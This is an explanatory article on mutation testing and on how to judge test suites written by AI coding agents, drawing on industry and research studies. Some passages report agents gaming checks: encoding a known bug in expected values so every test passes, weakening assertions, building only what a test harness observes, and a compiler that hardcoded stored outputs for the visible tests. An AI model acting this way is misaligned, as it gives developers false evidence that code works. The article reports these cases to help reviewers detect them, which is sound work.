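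Flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, distort the results. If one fails by chance while a mutant is running, the tool counts the mutant as killed even though the mutant didn't cause the failure. Egashira and colleagues ran each suite three times on the unchanged program and removed tests whose results varied. Three runs will usually miss a test that fails once in a hundred, so it is worth rerunning the tests when a kill is surprising.

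Beller, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry*, used another safeguard at Facebook. They added a logging statement to the changed code and ignored failures from tests that never reached it. This keeps unrelated flaky tests from being counted as killing the mutant, though a flaky test that does reach the changed code can still fail by chance and be counted.

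### When an agent writes tests to kill mutants

A list of survivors looks like an ideal task for an agent, since each entry is specific and a tool can check the result. Otterson (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, using four Python modules with five repetitions on each. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a test suite, mutmut found the survivors, and the same model then received the changed lines and wrote tests to kill them, for up to four rounds. The extra rounds killed an average of 78% of the survivors (95% interval: 59% to 94%).

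This is a small study by one author, who had an AI assistant draft the manuscript, but he published the plan in advance and compared each suite before and after the extra rounds. In repeated attempts at one module, the model's first suite killed anywhere from 50 to 168 mutants, so one score is a poor measure of the agent that wrote the suite.

The procedure discarded generated tests that failed on the unchanged code, so it would also have discarded any that exposed a bug there.

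Suppose the shipping function's suite lacks T3, so the ">=" mutant survives, and the reviewer tells an agent to kill every survivor. The current code and the mutant differ only for a non-member's $50 order, for which the code returns 55 and the mutant returns 50. Any test that passes on the current code and fails on the mutant is fault-enforcing. The agent can therefore complete its task only by writing T3 or something very like it, and doing so will raise the mutation score.

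Chasing a perfect score can also produce tests of things nobody needs, such as the starting size of a list.

It is safer to tell the agent to explain each surviving mutant before it writes a test. The agent should give an input for which the current code and the mutant produce different results, both results, and the sentence in the requirement that shows which result is correct. If the requirement supports the current code, the agent can add the test. If it supports the mutant, the agent should report a bug. If no sentence shows which is correct, the product owner has to decide. The reviewer then has to check only the input, the expected value and the quoted sentence. Killing the mutant afterwards confirms that the test detects the change.

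### Mutants in code review at Google and Facebook

Google began using mutation testing in 2014. By 2021 its system showed surviving mutants as comments in code review, where developers could mark them "Please fix" or "Not useful". It mutated only changed lines that tests already ran, made at most one mutant per line, and limited how many it displayed.

Even with those limits, developers initially judged 85% of the displayed mutants unproductive, according to Petrović and colleagues, meaning that the mutants were equivalent or that a test for them wouldn't have improved the suite. The team used this feedback to write rules for skipping code that wasn't worth mutating, such as logging. Over six years, these rules raised the share of productive mutants from 15% to 89%. A team that tries a tool with default settings may therefore get a discouraging first list of surviving mutants, and should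 record which kinds it rejects.

*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) examined how developers responded to mutants, using data on almost 15 million of them. The more often reviewers and code authors had seen mutants in a file, the more test code they changed alongside it (a rank correlation of 0.9, where 1 would be a perfectly consistent rise). Files for which developers saw only coverage reports showed no such increase. Fewer mutants also survived in new changes over time, so the tests caught more than the mutants that had prompted them. Projects chose whether to join, so this wasn't a randomised experiment, but the researchers ruled out some other explanations, such as differences in how they had sampled the files.

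At Facebook, Beller and colleagues tried to make mutants more realistic by learning mutation operators from past bugs, some from Defects4J and others from the company's own crashes and failed tests. One operator removed a check for a missing value, reversing a common crash fix. Over two months the system created more than 15,000 mutants, and more than half survived.

The researchers then showed surviving mutants to 26 developers, most of whom hadn't heard of mutation testing. 22 agreed that the mutant exposed a lack of testing, but only 11 or 12 (the paper gives both numbers) said they would add a test or had already done so. One developer's code was about to be retired, and another's mutant affected only a logged value. Some were working on new code that would soon change, some lacked time, and some wanted the tool to write the test. A surviving mutant can therefore reveal a real gap that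 a team has good reason to leave open.

### Meta's systems that write the tests too

Meta later built ACH, a system that writes both the mutants and the tests. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes how it starts from a concern stated in ordinary language. In the trial, the concern was privacy, and ACH used Llama 3.1 70B to introduce bugs similar to a past privacy fault. It gave the model the existing tests, kept only the mutants those tests missed, tried to remove equivalent ones, and had the model write a test to kill each of the rest.

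In late 2024, ACH processed 10,795 Android classes and produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests. It classified 4,660 of these as different from the original and generated 571 tests that killed mutants. Almost half of the tests, 277, added no line coverage, so a tool that kept only coverage-raising tests would have discarded them.

Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. Of the tests they rated for relevance to privacy, they considered only 36% definitely or possibly relevant, but they accepted many others for covering an awkward case or previously untested code. Engineers accepted 90% of the tests at Messenger and 56% at WhatsApp, a difference that Foster and colleagues think may reflect the teams' cultures. The acceptance rate shows how many tests engineers found worth keeping, but it doesn't measure how many had correct expected values.

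ACH also had a language model look for equivalent mutants. The researchers checked its answers by hand on 381 mutants, of which 137 were equivalent:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| With simple text processing first | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Precision is the share of mutants labeled equivalent that really were equivalent. Recall is the share of equivalent mutants that the method found. The large improvement came from removing copies identical to the original and stripping out comments added by the mutant-writing model. In 93 of the 381 mutants, that model had only added a comment claiming to introduce a bug, and the detector often misclassified these mutants as real changes. Foster and colleagues say that the final figures reflect how obvious most of these cases were, so a detector may do much worse on subtle mutants.

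ACH showed engineers at Meta only tests that had already killed a mutant, so they didn't have to sort through equivalent mutants. But the tests also had to pass on the existing class, which the prompt described as correct. ACH can therefore produce tests that guard against future faults but require the code to keep an existing one.

Meta's follow-up, *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that compares new code with the previous version. The system uses models to infer what a code change is meant to do and what could go wrong. It plants those faults in the old version to create mutants, and writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on the mutants. It then runs the tests on the proposed change.

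Suppose the shop's released code correctly used ">=", and the agent changed it to ">" while adding a feature. Mutating the released code to use ">" would lead to a test that expects 50 for a $50 order, and that test would fail on the agent's version before anyone merged it.

This approach produced at least one failing test for 7.9% of the code changes it examined, compared with 1.6% for ACH, which did not use information about the change. Many of these failures come from intended changes in behaviour. The team filtered the failing tests and asked 41 engineers whether the new behaviour was expected. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. The other engineers could usually dismiss the question within a few minutes.

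Reviewers can copy the form of that question. "A $50 order used to cost $50 and now costs $55. Is that intended?" is easier to answer than a request to inspect a test. Like any comparison with an earlier release, this kind of question won't reveal bugs that were already there.

### Whether killing mutants predicts catching real bugs

The study by Zhao and colleagues is the most direct evidence for AI-written tests. As in their study of tests written from buggy code, they used 318 Defects4J methods and 11 models, which wrote 101,123 tests. For the main comparison, they gave the models the fixed code. A suite counted as catching the bug if at least one of its tests revealed the fault.

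Two of the models ran in two modes, giving 13 sets of results to compare. Models with higher mutation scores caught more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none). Branch coverage had the same correlation with real bugs caught. Leaving uncovered mutants out of the mutation score lowered its correlation to 0.49, which chance could explain with so few models. That is a reason to keep them in.

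The researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 methods and compared the average mutation score of the tests with the share of bugs they caught. Within a single model's output, the correlation was weak. So if an agent's tests score 85% on one pull request and 75% on another, the difference is weak evidence that the first suite would catch more real bugs. The groups contained different methods with different bugs, though, so this result doesn't show whether adding a test for a particular surviving mutant helps.

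Petrović and colleagues looked back at fixes for high-priority faults at Google and at the earlier changes that had introduced those faults. They report that mutation testing of the earlier change would have shown a surviving mutant that the tests added with the fix later killed, so the surviving mutants were close to real faults. But this is hindsight. To prevent the fault, a developer would have had to act on the right mutant and work out the correct behaviour.

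Mutants may also be unrepresentative of real faults. Egashira and colleagues warn that theirs may not resemble the faults that occur in practice, and that they inherit any bugs in the reference program. A mutation score also counts all mutants equally, whether they are easy or hard to kill, trivial or serious. A suite can therefore score well by killing hundreds of changes to text formatting, yet miss the one that lets a customer see another customer's orders.

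Reviewers therefore learn more from the individual surviving mutants than from the percentage, especially those in code that handles money, access or stored data. The Google result depends on a developer investigating the surviving mutant and finding out what the program should do. An agent that copies the expected value from the current code can kill the same mutant without noticing the fault beside it.

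## How strong AI-written suites prove to be when measured

A mutation score describes a single suite. Results from many suites could help a reviewer predict how strong the next one will be, but they seem at first to contradict each other. Claude Opus 5's tests caught 55.5% of the planted faults in TestSuiteBench, Egashira and colleagues' benchmark of command-line programs. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on other projects, where its tests caught 81.8% and the projects' human-written tests caught 62.5%. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (Leith, 2026) found Claude's tests about equal to those of two mature projects. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reported the widest gap, with a model's tests catching 69% of real bugs and human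 tests catching 17.2%.

The four studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| Study | Who wrote the tests | What the writer had | Compared with | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | six models from 2026 | a detailed specification, but no program | an agent-built suite that catches every planted fault by design | a test fails when the program breaks one requirement |
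| Pasternak and colleagues | Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, with models from 2026 | finished code, which the agent could run | the projects' human-written suites | a test fails after a small change to the code |
| Leith | Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 2026 | the code it was writing at the time | single tests from Django and pandas | the test fails on a fault in the code it covers, and has no serious design flaw |
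| Vathana and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025 | the faulty function, a description of the bug and its fix | tests that people wrote without knowing of the bug | the test fails before the fix and passes after it |

### One model, two scores

In TestSuiteBench, each agent had to write a complete test suite from a specification, typically about 5,600 words long, without seeing the program. Egashira and colleagues ran each suite on the original program, which they treated as correct, and discarded the tests that failed. They then ran the remaining tests on an average of 74 mutants per program. They also had each agent write the program itself from the same specification and ran the reference tests on the result.

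| Model | Mutants killed | Its tests that pass on the correct program | Reference tests that its own program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

On average, 88% of the tests passed on the correct program, so most of them checked for the correct behavior. The stronger models also implemented the specifications well enough that their programs passed about nine in ten reference tests, but their test suites still missed around half of the faults or more.

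When GPT-5.6 Sol had the working program as well as the specification, the share of its tests that passed on that program rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of mutants it killed rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Uncertainty about the right answers therefore doesn't explain the low scores, which Egashira and colleagues attribute to suites that are too small and leave out combinations of inputs. One of their mutants of the code-search tool ast-grep missed `await` expressions in JavaScript when the user didn't name a file to search. Claude Opus 5 tested `await` only in Python and searched JavaScript only for a different pattern. It named a file in both tests, so its suite never combined the three conditions needed to expose the fault.

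Claude Opus 5's suites killed 54% of all the mutants, and adding the suites from two other agents, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, raised this only to 59%.

Pasternak and colleagues gave their agents finished code, so the agents could see every branch that needed a test. Their tool also introduced up to 120 small faults per project, such as a plus swapped for a minus, and a test that runs the changed line and checks the result will often catch one. Egashira and colleagues instead selected faults that few tests would catch. For 73% of them, only one test in the reference suite caught the fault, and the reference suites had a median of 679 tests. Deleting half of a reference suite at random would leave about half of that 73% uncaught, so an agent needs a very thorough suite to score well.

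The shipping example shows the same difference. The agent's four tests killed seven of the eight mutants that changed a symbol or a number, but missed the version that compared the list price, instead of the discounted price, with the $50 limit.

GPT-5.6 Sol also did much worse in TestSuiteBench, scoring 37.7% compared with 72.4% in the other study. The other study used a higher reasoning setting, but even at a very high setting the model reached only 46.5% in TestSuiteBench. The task and the choice of faults therefore seem to matter more than the amount of reasoning. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, and the TestSuiteBench programs were also larger, so the contribution of each is unknown.

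Most projects have much thinner specifications than TestSuiteBench provides. When Egashira and colleagues replaced their own specifications with the official documentation for 30 extensively documented programs, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because they had derived the faults from their own specifications and an agent can't test a rule it hasn't been given. A reviewer faces the same problem when a ticket leaves out a rule.

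### More tests, and larger projects

Pasternak and colleagues used 240 open-source projects of up to 10,000 lines, divided equally between Python, C++ and Rust. They removed the human tests and asked each agent to write a new suite. To make it harder for the models to reproduce tests from their training data, they also renamed things in the code and deleted most of its documentation. The scores are averages over projects:

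| | Claude Code (Opus 5) | Cursor (Grok 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants killed, all 240 projects | 81.8% | 77.6% | 72.4% | 62.5% |
| Mutants killed, 90 small projects | 86.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% | 67.4% |
| Mutants killed, 60 large projects | 75.2% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Tests that pass with every function emptied | 13.5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |
| Mutants killed per test | 0.33 | 0.48 | 1.59 | 8.40 |
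| Tests per project | 299 | 162 | 47 | 263 |

The agents' lead over people shrinks as projects grow. In projects with more than 5,000 lines, Codex did no better than people, and only Claude Code was still far ahead. The agents also killed a smaller share of mutants in C++ than in Python. Claude Code's share fell from 89.1% in Python to 74.6% in C++, and the other two agents dropped by similar amounts.

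For the fourth row, the researchers replaced the body of every function with a stub that does no work and counted the tests that still passed. They call these tests vacuous, but some may be useful. A test that an empty order has no discount could pass on a stub and still catch a real mistake. The measure also misses weak tests. In Python the stub returns `None`, and `None > 0` raises an error, so T4 (`result > 0`) would fail on the stub and not count as vacuous.

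Kills per test are even harder to interpret, because the highest possible average falls as a suite grows. With at most 120 mutants per project, a suite of 300 tests can't average more than 0.4 kills per test, however good the tests are, so the 25-fold gap in the table between human tests and Claude Code's isn't a reliable measure of their relative quality. The human average of 8.40 also comes mostly from the C++ projects, where it was 21.3. In Python, human tests averaged 1.4 kills and Codex's averaged 1.1. In Rust, the averages were 2.5 and 1.7.

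Pasternak and colleagues conclude that much of the agents' advantage comes from writing more tests. Claude Code typically wrote over seven times as many as people did. (The average of 263 for people seems to reflect some very large Python suites.) Suite size had a similar effect in TestSuiteBench, where Claude Opus 5 wrote 9% fewer tests than were in the reference suites and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 80% fewer. Extra tests catch extra faults, but someone has to read and maintain them.

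### Judging tests one at a time

Single tests score much lower than whole suites. Run individually, the four shipping tests kill an average of 37.5% of the eight mutants, while the suite kills 87.5%.

Leith scored tests individually, so his kill rates of around 50% can't be compared with the 81.8% above. The AI-written tests came mainly from Extractor, a Python tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written under his direction over several weeks. In 78% of the episodes in which Claude wrote or changed tests, nobody had asked it to. Leith compared a sample of these tests with samples from Django and pandas:

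| | Extractor (Claude) | Django | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that fail when someone undoes the accompanying code change | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Mutants killed in the code that changed with the test | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Mutants killed in the code that the test runs | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Tests with a critical flaw | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Tests with a moderate flaw | 19.4% | 12.9% | 14.8% |

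The first row overstates how strong the tests are. If a change introduced a new function, undoing the change removes that function, so any test that calls it fails before checking anything. Leith counted such failures as successes. Three of the seven Extractor tests with the weakest assertions passed the check this way.

The last two rows come from a rubric with seven questions:

- Does the assertion check what the test's name or comment claims?
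- Is it as precise as that claim allows?
- Does it check an outcome, or an incidental detail of the code?
- Does the test contain a known bad pattern, such as discarding an exception?
- Does the set-up create the situation the test is supposed to cover?
- Does anything explain the test's purpose?
- Does the test check one thing?

AI agents answered these questions for each test and proposed a severity for each flaw. Three more agents reviewed every flaw proposed as critical, and a person then checked those that remained. The moderate ratings didn't get the same human check. The rubric also missed some defective tests. When Leith had agents examine 42 Extractor tests with low kill rates, they found five with defects, three of which his earlier checks had missed.

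One critical flaw was in a test for a function that looks up an image by its path. According to its description, the test showed that an exact match takes priority over a partial one. But its set-up contained only one image, so both rules returned the same image, and the test still passed after Leith disabled exact matching. Adding a second image that also partly matches would fix the test.

The paper's claim that Claude's tests are "not weaker" is based on upper limits for how much worse they could plausibly be. For critical flaws, the limit is 3.2 percentage points above the pandas rate, at 95% confidence. Since the pandas rate was only 0.3%, Claude's could still be ten times as high. The number of Extractor tests also overstates how much independent evidence they provide, because 234 of those in the second row came from 48 code changes, while each Django test came from a different change.

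Leith found somewhat higher rates of critical flaws in tests by recent Claude models in two other projects, Quay (3.7%) and AWX (2.9%). In Quay, the rate was 10.3% for tests by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models. Other changes in the project may have contributed to the improvement, but results for older models probably understate how well current ones do. All of these tests are in Python, which Leith suspects is the language Claude handles best.

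### How good the human tests were

Saying that AI-written tests are as good as human tests means little unless we know how much the human tests catch. Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain measured this for the developers' own suites in eleven Java libraries in *Covered Is Not Checked* (2026). Each yes-or-no decision in the code has two branch outcomes. For every outcome that the tests covered, the researchers forced the program to go the other way and checked whether any test failed.

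The tests covered 32,944 of the libraries' 51,382 outcomes. They detected the reversal for 79.8% of the covered outcomes and missed it for 18.2%. The other 2.0% were unclear. The share missed ranged from 5.4% to 25.0% across libraries. Even among methods with every outcome covered, a third had at least one reversal that the tests missed. In one such method, which describes a command-line option in words, the tests missed seven of eight reversals because they checked only that the text existed and began correctly.

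A missed reversal can have causes other than a weak assertion. Of the 22 that the researchers examined, eleven needed a different input because both routes gave the same result for the existing ones. Eight didn't affect any result that mattered, two changed something visible that no test checked, and one came from a measurement error. More than half of the detections came from a crash rather than a failed assertion, so a suite with a high score may not have good assertions.

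The original shipping tests would get a perfect score on this measure, because reversing any of the function's four outcomes makes at least one test fail. Yet the code contains a bug, and T3 expects the wrong total.

Vathana and colleagues used a much weaker human baseline. For each of 29 real Python bugs, their system gave Gemini 2.5 Flash material that included the function, a description of the bug and the change that fixed it, and the model wrote one test. These tests caught 20 of the bugs, while the existing human tests caught five. But people had written the existing tests before the bugs came to light, or without reference to them. The selection of bugs also put the human tests at a disadvantage, because a bug they caught would usually have been fixed before it could enter a collection like this.

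This is therefore not a fair comparison of how well people and models write tests. Vathana and colleagues acknowledge that a fair one would need human testers with the same information. They did include eight functions for which a person and the model had equal information, but their figures for bugs caught cover only the 29 real bugs. More narrowly, the result does show that when a team fixes a bug, having a model write a new test is clearly better than relying on the tests the team already has, though the model missed nine bugs even with the fix available.

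The model's tests and the human ones had similar line coverage across all the study's tasks (88.5% and 84.8%), so coverage would not have revealed the difference in bugs caught.

The advantage of AI-written tests over human-written ones shrinks as the human tests improve. It was largest against tests written without knowledge of the bug, smaller against the suites of modest open-source projects, and absent against Django and pandas, where a second developer reviews each test and users report bugs. The studies differ in other ways too, but a reviewer at a company with a mature suite shouldn't expect an agent to improve on it as much as the 240-project averages suggest. Pasternak and colleagues make a similar point about large companies' tests.

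### Wrong expected values can raise the score

Egashira and colleagues, Pasternak and colleagues, and Leith all treat the existing code as correct when they measure how many mutants a suite catches, so a test that expects buggy behavior can earn credit, as T3 did. The agents in TestSuiteBench couldn't copy a bug from the code, but they could copy one from the specification, because it describes what the original program does.

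A separate analysis of 675 Codex runs shows how these tests arise. In one run, the agent was testing a geometry library and noted that the program calculated a circle's area as 2πr² instead of πr². But its final suite required an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2, instead of the correct 4π. The agent had instructions not to change the program and to finish with every test passing. It could have followed both by leaving out the area test, and it could also have reported the bug without breaking either.

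Pasternak and colleagues found evidence of bad expected values or weakened assertions in 11.1% of the runs. The true share may be higher, because an agent that doesn't notice a bug won't mention it in the record. In 15.3% of runs, the agent left relevant code unread or knowingly skipped something it should have tested, and in 55.7% it didn't try to measure coverage.

They then wrote instructions aimed at these problems. The agent had to list all the source files first, work out expected values independently of the program's output, and use a coverage report to find gaps. On 41 projects, the share of mutants killed rose from 70.0% to 73.6%. This compares one run per project with the average of three, so the gain is uncertain, but the instructions are easy to try. The score doesn't measure whether the instructions also reduced the number of wrong expected values.

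### Applying the figures to one suite

These percentages do not give the chance that a particular suite will catch the next bug, because planted faults differ from real ones and scores vary widely between projects. The human average of 62.5% in the 240 projects is also not a pass mark for a suite measured with another tool or on other code.

The studies are more useful for deciding where to look. If a capable agent worked from a clear specification, most of its expected values will probably be right, and the suite is more likely to be missing combinations of inputs. For each requirement, the reviewer can list the conditions that interact, such as the shop's discount and its $50 limit, and check that at least one test combines them. Agents did worse in larger projects and in C++, so suites for those projects need a closer search for gaps.

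If Leith's rates for Extractor applied, 50 Python tests from a recent Claude model would include about one with a critical flaw and ten with a moderate one. That justifies reading each test of important behaviour, even when the suite has a high score.

A reviewer can get better evidence about a particular suite by changing the code to violate several of the product's requirements, one at a time, and counting how many of these faults the tests catch. A small sample still leaves a lot of doubt, because a suite that catches ten out of ten randomly chosen faults could still miss a quarter of all faults of that kind.

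## Checking that the tests reach the real product

A suite can catch every fault the reviewer plants and still run different code from what customers use. A mock may replace the component that matters, the test data may look nothing like real data, or the test may call a function that the live product never uses. The assertion can then be correct and still provide no evidence about the product. The reviewer can find such tests by checking which real code ran between the input and the assertion.

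### A payment service that approves everything

Suppose the shop's checkout works out the total, sends it to a payment service and reports the result:

```
def checkout(price, member, payments):
    answer = payments.charge(total(price, member))
    return "paid" if answer == "approved" else "declined"
```

The agent tests it with a mock in place of the payment service:

```
def test_customer_can_pay():
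    payments = Mock()
    payments.charge.return_value = "approved"
    assert checkout(50, False, payments) == "paid"
```

The assertion is right, because an approved payment should produce a paid order. But the mock approves any amount, so the test passes even though `total` still contains the shipping bug and returns 55. The test runs `total`, but the result can't affect whether the test passes. The test checks only that the checkout turns "approved" into "paid".

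One more line improves it a lot:

```
    payments.charge.assert_called_once_with(50)
```

Now the test fails, because the checkout tries to charge 55. Checks like this need care, because another line may have triggered the call, as in the Django `flush()` case. They also can't show what the real service would do with the number. Many payment services expect amounts in cents. If this one does, the corrected checkout will charge the customer 50 cents, and the test will require that amount. The agent wrote the code and the mock from the same understanding of the service, so any misunderstanding is in both.

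Python's `Mock` also accepts any method name, so the test would pass even if the real service had no method called `charge`. `create_autospec` builds a stricter mock from the real class, which rejects unknown methods and calls with the wrong number of arguments. It doesn't check whether the argument values are correct, so the test could still pass if the code sent an amount in dollars to a service that expects cents.

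### Unrealistic data and unused code

Test data can mislead in the same way a mock can. Suppose every customer in the shop's test database has a membership field set to true or false, but the field is empty in real accounts imported from an older system. Python treats an empty value as false in `if member`, so members with imported accounts would pay full price while every test passed.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a large C compiler under human supervision. Its developers tested it against a standard collection of more than 900 programs during development, and it passed them all. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran the compiler on 299 tests, about half of them from the same collection, and it passed 83.3%. Nearly all the failures came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted, such as one with a `break` outside any loop. The standard collection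 checks that valid programs work, so it couldn't reveal this gap.

Tests can also call code that users never reach. The shop might have a tested `total` function while the website calculates the price in a separate script. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) found that agents sometimes build software this way.

Their task was to rebuild a data table, a web component with rows that users can sort and select, as a reusable library in a different framework. The original component served as the specification, and it passes all 222 of the researchers' browser tests. Browser tests need a page to act on, so these ran against a demo application that was supposed to use the library.

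The researchers ran GitHub's Copilot command-line agent 18 times, half with Claude Opus 4.7 and half with GPT-5.5. In six runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other twelve, it could run the tests and see the names of failing ones, but couldn't read their code. In six of those twelve, the researchers also told it to treat the tests as a development aid and not as the goal. They then checked whether the demo used the library for selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation, or had its own code for them.

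| | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs where the demo replaced part of the library |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, no access to the tests | 165 to 189 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT, no access to the tests | 148 to 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude, able to run the tests | 222 every time | 2 of 6 |
| GPT, able to run the tests | 221 or 222 in five runs, 161 in one | 5 of 6 |

In the run that scored 161, GPT had access to the tests but never ran them. In every run where GPT used them, it put tested behaviour into the demo and left the library unused or incomplete. One of these runs scored 221 with no library, only a single application file of 1,758 lines. In another, GPT planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

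The zeros in the table need some caution because agents without the tests had no demo in which to put the behaviour. They didn't build one, so the researchers wrote a demo for each run and connected it to the library themselves. The agents did deliver real libraries with working code for all four functions, but each had between 33 and 74 behaviours missing or wrong. Their own unit tests never operated the table in a browser. One agent considered a browser test but decided that its unit tests "cover the logic".

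With one task and 18 runs, the experiment can't show how common the problem is, but it shows that a score of 222 out of 222 can come from testing the wrong program. Reviewers can copy the check Ma and colleagues used, which was to replace a library method with one that did nothing and rerun the tests. In one GPT run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so they couldn't have depended on the library. In a Claude run that did use its library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail.

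This works like the hand-planted faults described earlier, except that the reviewer has to put the fault in the component that will ship. A fault in the demo would have made the tests fail in both runs.

### How often agents use mocks, and when mocks are enough

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) covers 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the others.

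Part of that gap could arise because agents work in projects that use more mocks anyway, so the researchers also compared agents with other contributors inside the same project:

| Agent commits in the project | Projects | Agents' test commits that add mocks (median) | Others' (median) | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 179 | 36% | 28% | small |
| 10 to 49 | 282 | 27% | 24% | negligible |

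Agents therefore seem to use mocks somewhat more often, mainly in projects where they do a lot of the work. The comparison may understate the difference, because developers can commit AI-written code without crediting an agent. But the study can't answer the question in its title, because it counted names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake" and didn't measure whether a mock was a sensible choice.

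It often is. Besides running quickly and reliably, a test with a mock narrows the search when it fails, because the cause is probably in the shop's own code. Mocks are also the easiest way to test rare errors. A real service won't time out on request, but one line makes a mock do so:

```
payments.charge.side_effect = TimeoutError
```

The test can then check that the checkout doesn't mark the order as paid or charge the customer twice. It makes sense to mock things the shop doesn't control, such as another company's service or the clock, and to leave the shop's own code real. A test of `checkout` that mocks `total` replaces the code most likely to be wrong.

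A mock is not enough when the result depends on how the real component behaves. For an outside service, the team needs a contract test, which sends the same request to the mock and to the real service (or the provider's test version) and checks that the answers agree. This would expose the confusion between dollars and cents if the test compares the amount charged as well as the word "approved". The team has to repeat the test from time to time because the service can change while the mock stays the same.

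An integration test checks how the shop's own parts work together by running several of them at once, for example the checkout with the real pricing code and a real database. The imported accounts with the empty membership field would make this test fail, as long as the test database includes one. Somebody has to run the product itself to check settings, passwords and page scripts that exist only in the deployed system.

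A team doesn't need to repeat every case at each level. Dozens of mocked tests can cover the prices and error messages, and a few slower tests that run the real components can confirm that the mocks behave the same way.

The team can state its policy on mocks in the instruction file that agents read at the start of a session. Hora and Robbes searched GitHub and found about 112,000 such files for Claude Code, of which 102,000 mentioned tests but only about 13,000 mentioned mocks. An instruction may not be enough. The browser-use project tells agents "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects", with an exception for the language model. The researchers still found five agent commits that added mocks to the project, and two seemed to fall outside the exception.

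### Following one order through the system

Ma and colleagues argue that a competent engineer checks a product through the same interface its users have. That means opening a website in a browser, sending requests to a web service, or running a command-line program. No agent did this unprompted in any of their 18 runs.

A reviewer can do it for one important action. In the shop, a member's order with a list price of $55 is a good choice, because it involves the discount, the free-shipping limit and the payment:

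1. Start the shop as it runs in production, but with a test database and the payment provider's test system.
2. Write down what should happen. The discount brings the goods to $49.50 and shipping adds $5, so the provider should record a charge of $54.50, and the receipt should show the same amount.
3. Place the order through the website, then look at the provider's record, the receipt and the stored order.
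4. Make `total` return 0 and place the order again. If the charge is still $54.50, the website gets its price from somewhere else.
5. With that fault still in place, run the agent's tests. Any price test that still passes doesn't depend on the function that customers use.

Afterwards the reviewer should restore `total`. A coverage tool can make the comparison more thorough by recording which files ran during the order and which ran during the agent's tests. Any file that appears only in the first list is part of the product that the tests never reached.

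One order covers only one route, and step 3 takes much longer than running a test suite. If the action matters enough, the team can automate it as a browser test.

### Tests the agent can run and tests it can't

The agents in *Building to the Test* couldn't read the tests, but being able to run them was enough to change what they built. A held-out test is one that the agent can neither see nor run while it works, so it can't adjust the program to make that test pass.

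*SpecBench* measures how much difference this makes. It has 30 tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. For each one, the agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests that mostly check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine the same features and, according to Zhao and colleagues, add no requirement that the specification doesn't contain. The measure is a subtraction:

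gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Agents passed almost all the visible tests, whichever model they used. Their scores on the held-out tests were lower and varied much more, and the gap between visible and held-out scores was larger for weaker models.

The most extreme result came from a task to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The compiler it wrote recognised each test program, looked up the stored output and produced code that printed it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

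An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The program managing the run kept whichever version had the best visible score, so it kept the table. A team that accepts the version with the most passing tests could make the same mistake.

Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database passed all its visible tests, including those for joining two tables and for grouping rows, but only 35% of the held-out ones. When a query did both, the grouping code couldn't find the columns that came from the joined table. *SpecBench* calls the whole gap between visible and held-out scores "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it stands for. That label seems too strong for the database, because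 the held-out tests were harder and an agent trying honestly could have produced the same unfinished program.

The gap tended to grow with the size of the program. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Giving the agents additional visible tests that combined features reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement there amounts to about three tests.

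A team can apply the same idea on a small scale with a few acceptance tests, which check a complete user task against the requirement. Someone writes these tests before the agent starts, or independently of its work, and keeps them where the agent can't access them. A separate service runs them when the agent has finished. The most useful ones combine rules that the visible tests check separately. For the shop, the member's $55 order is a better held-out test than another check of the discount alone.

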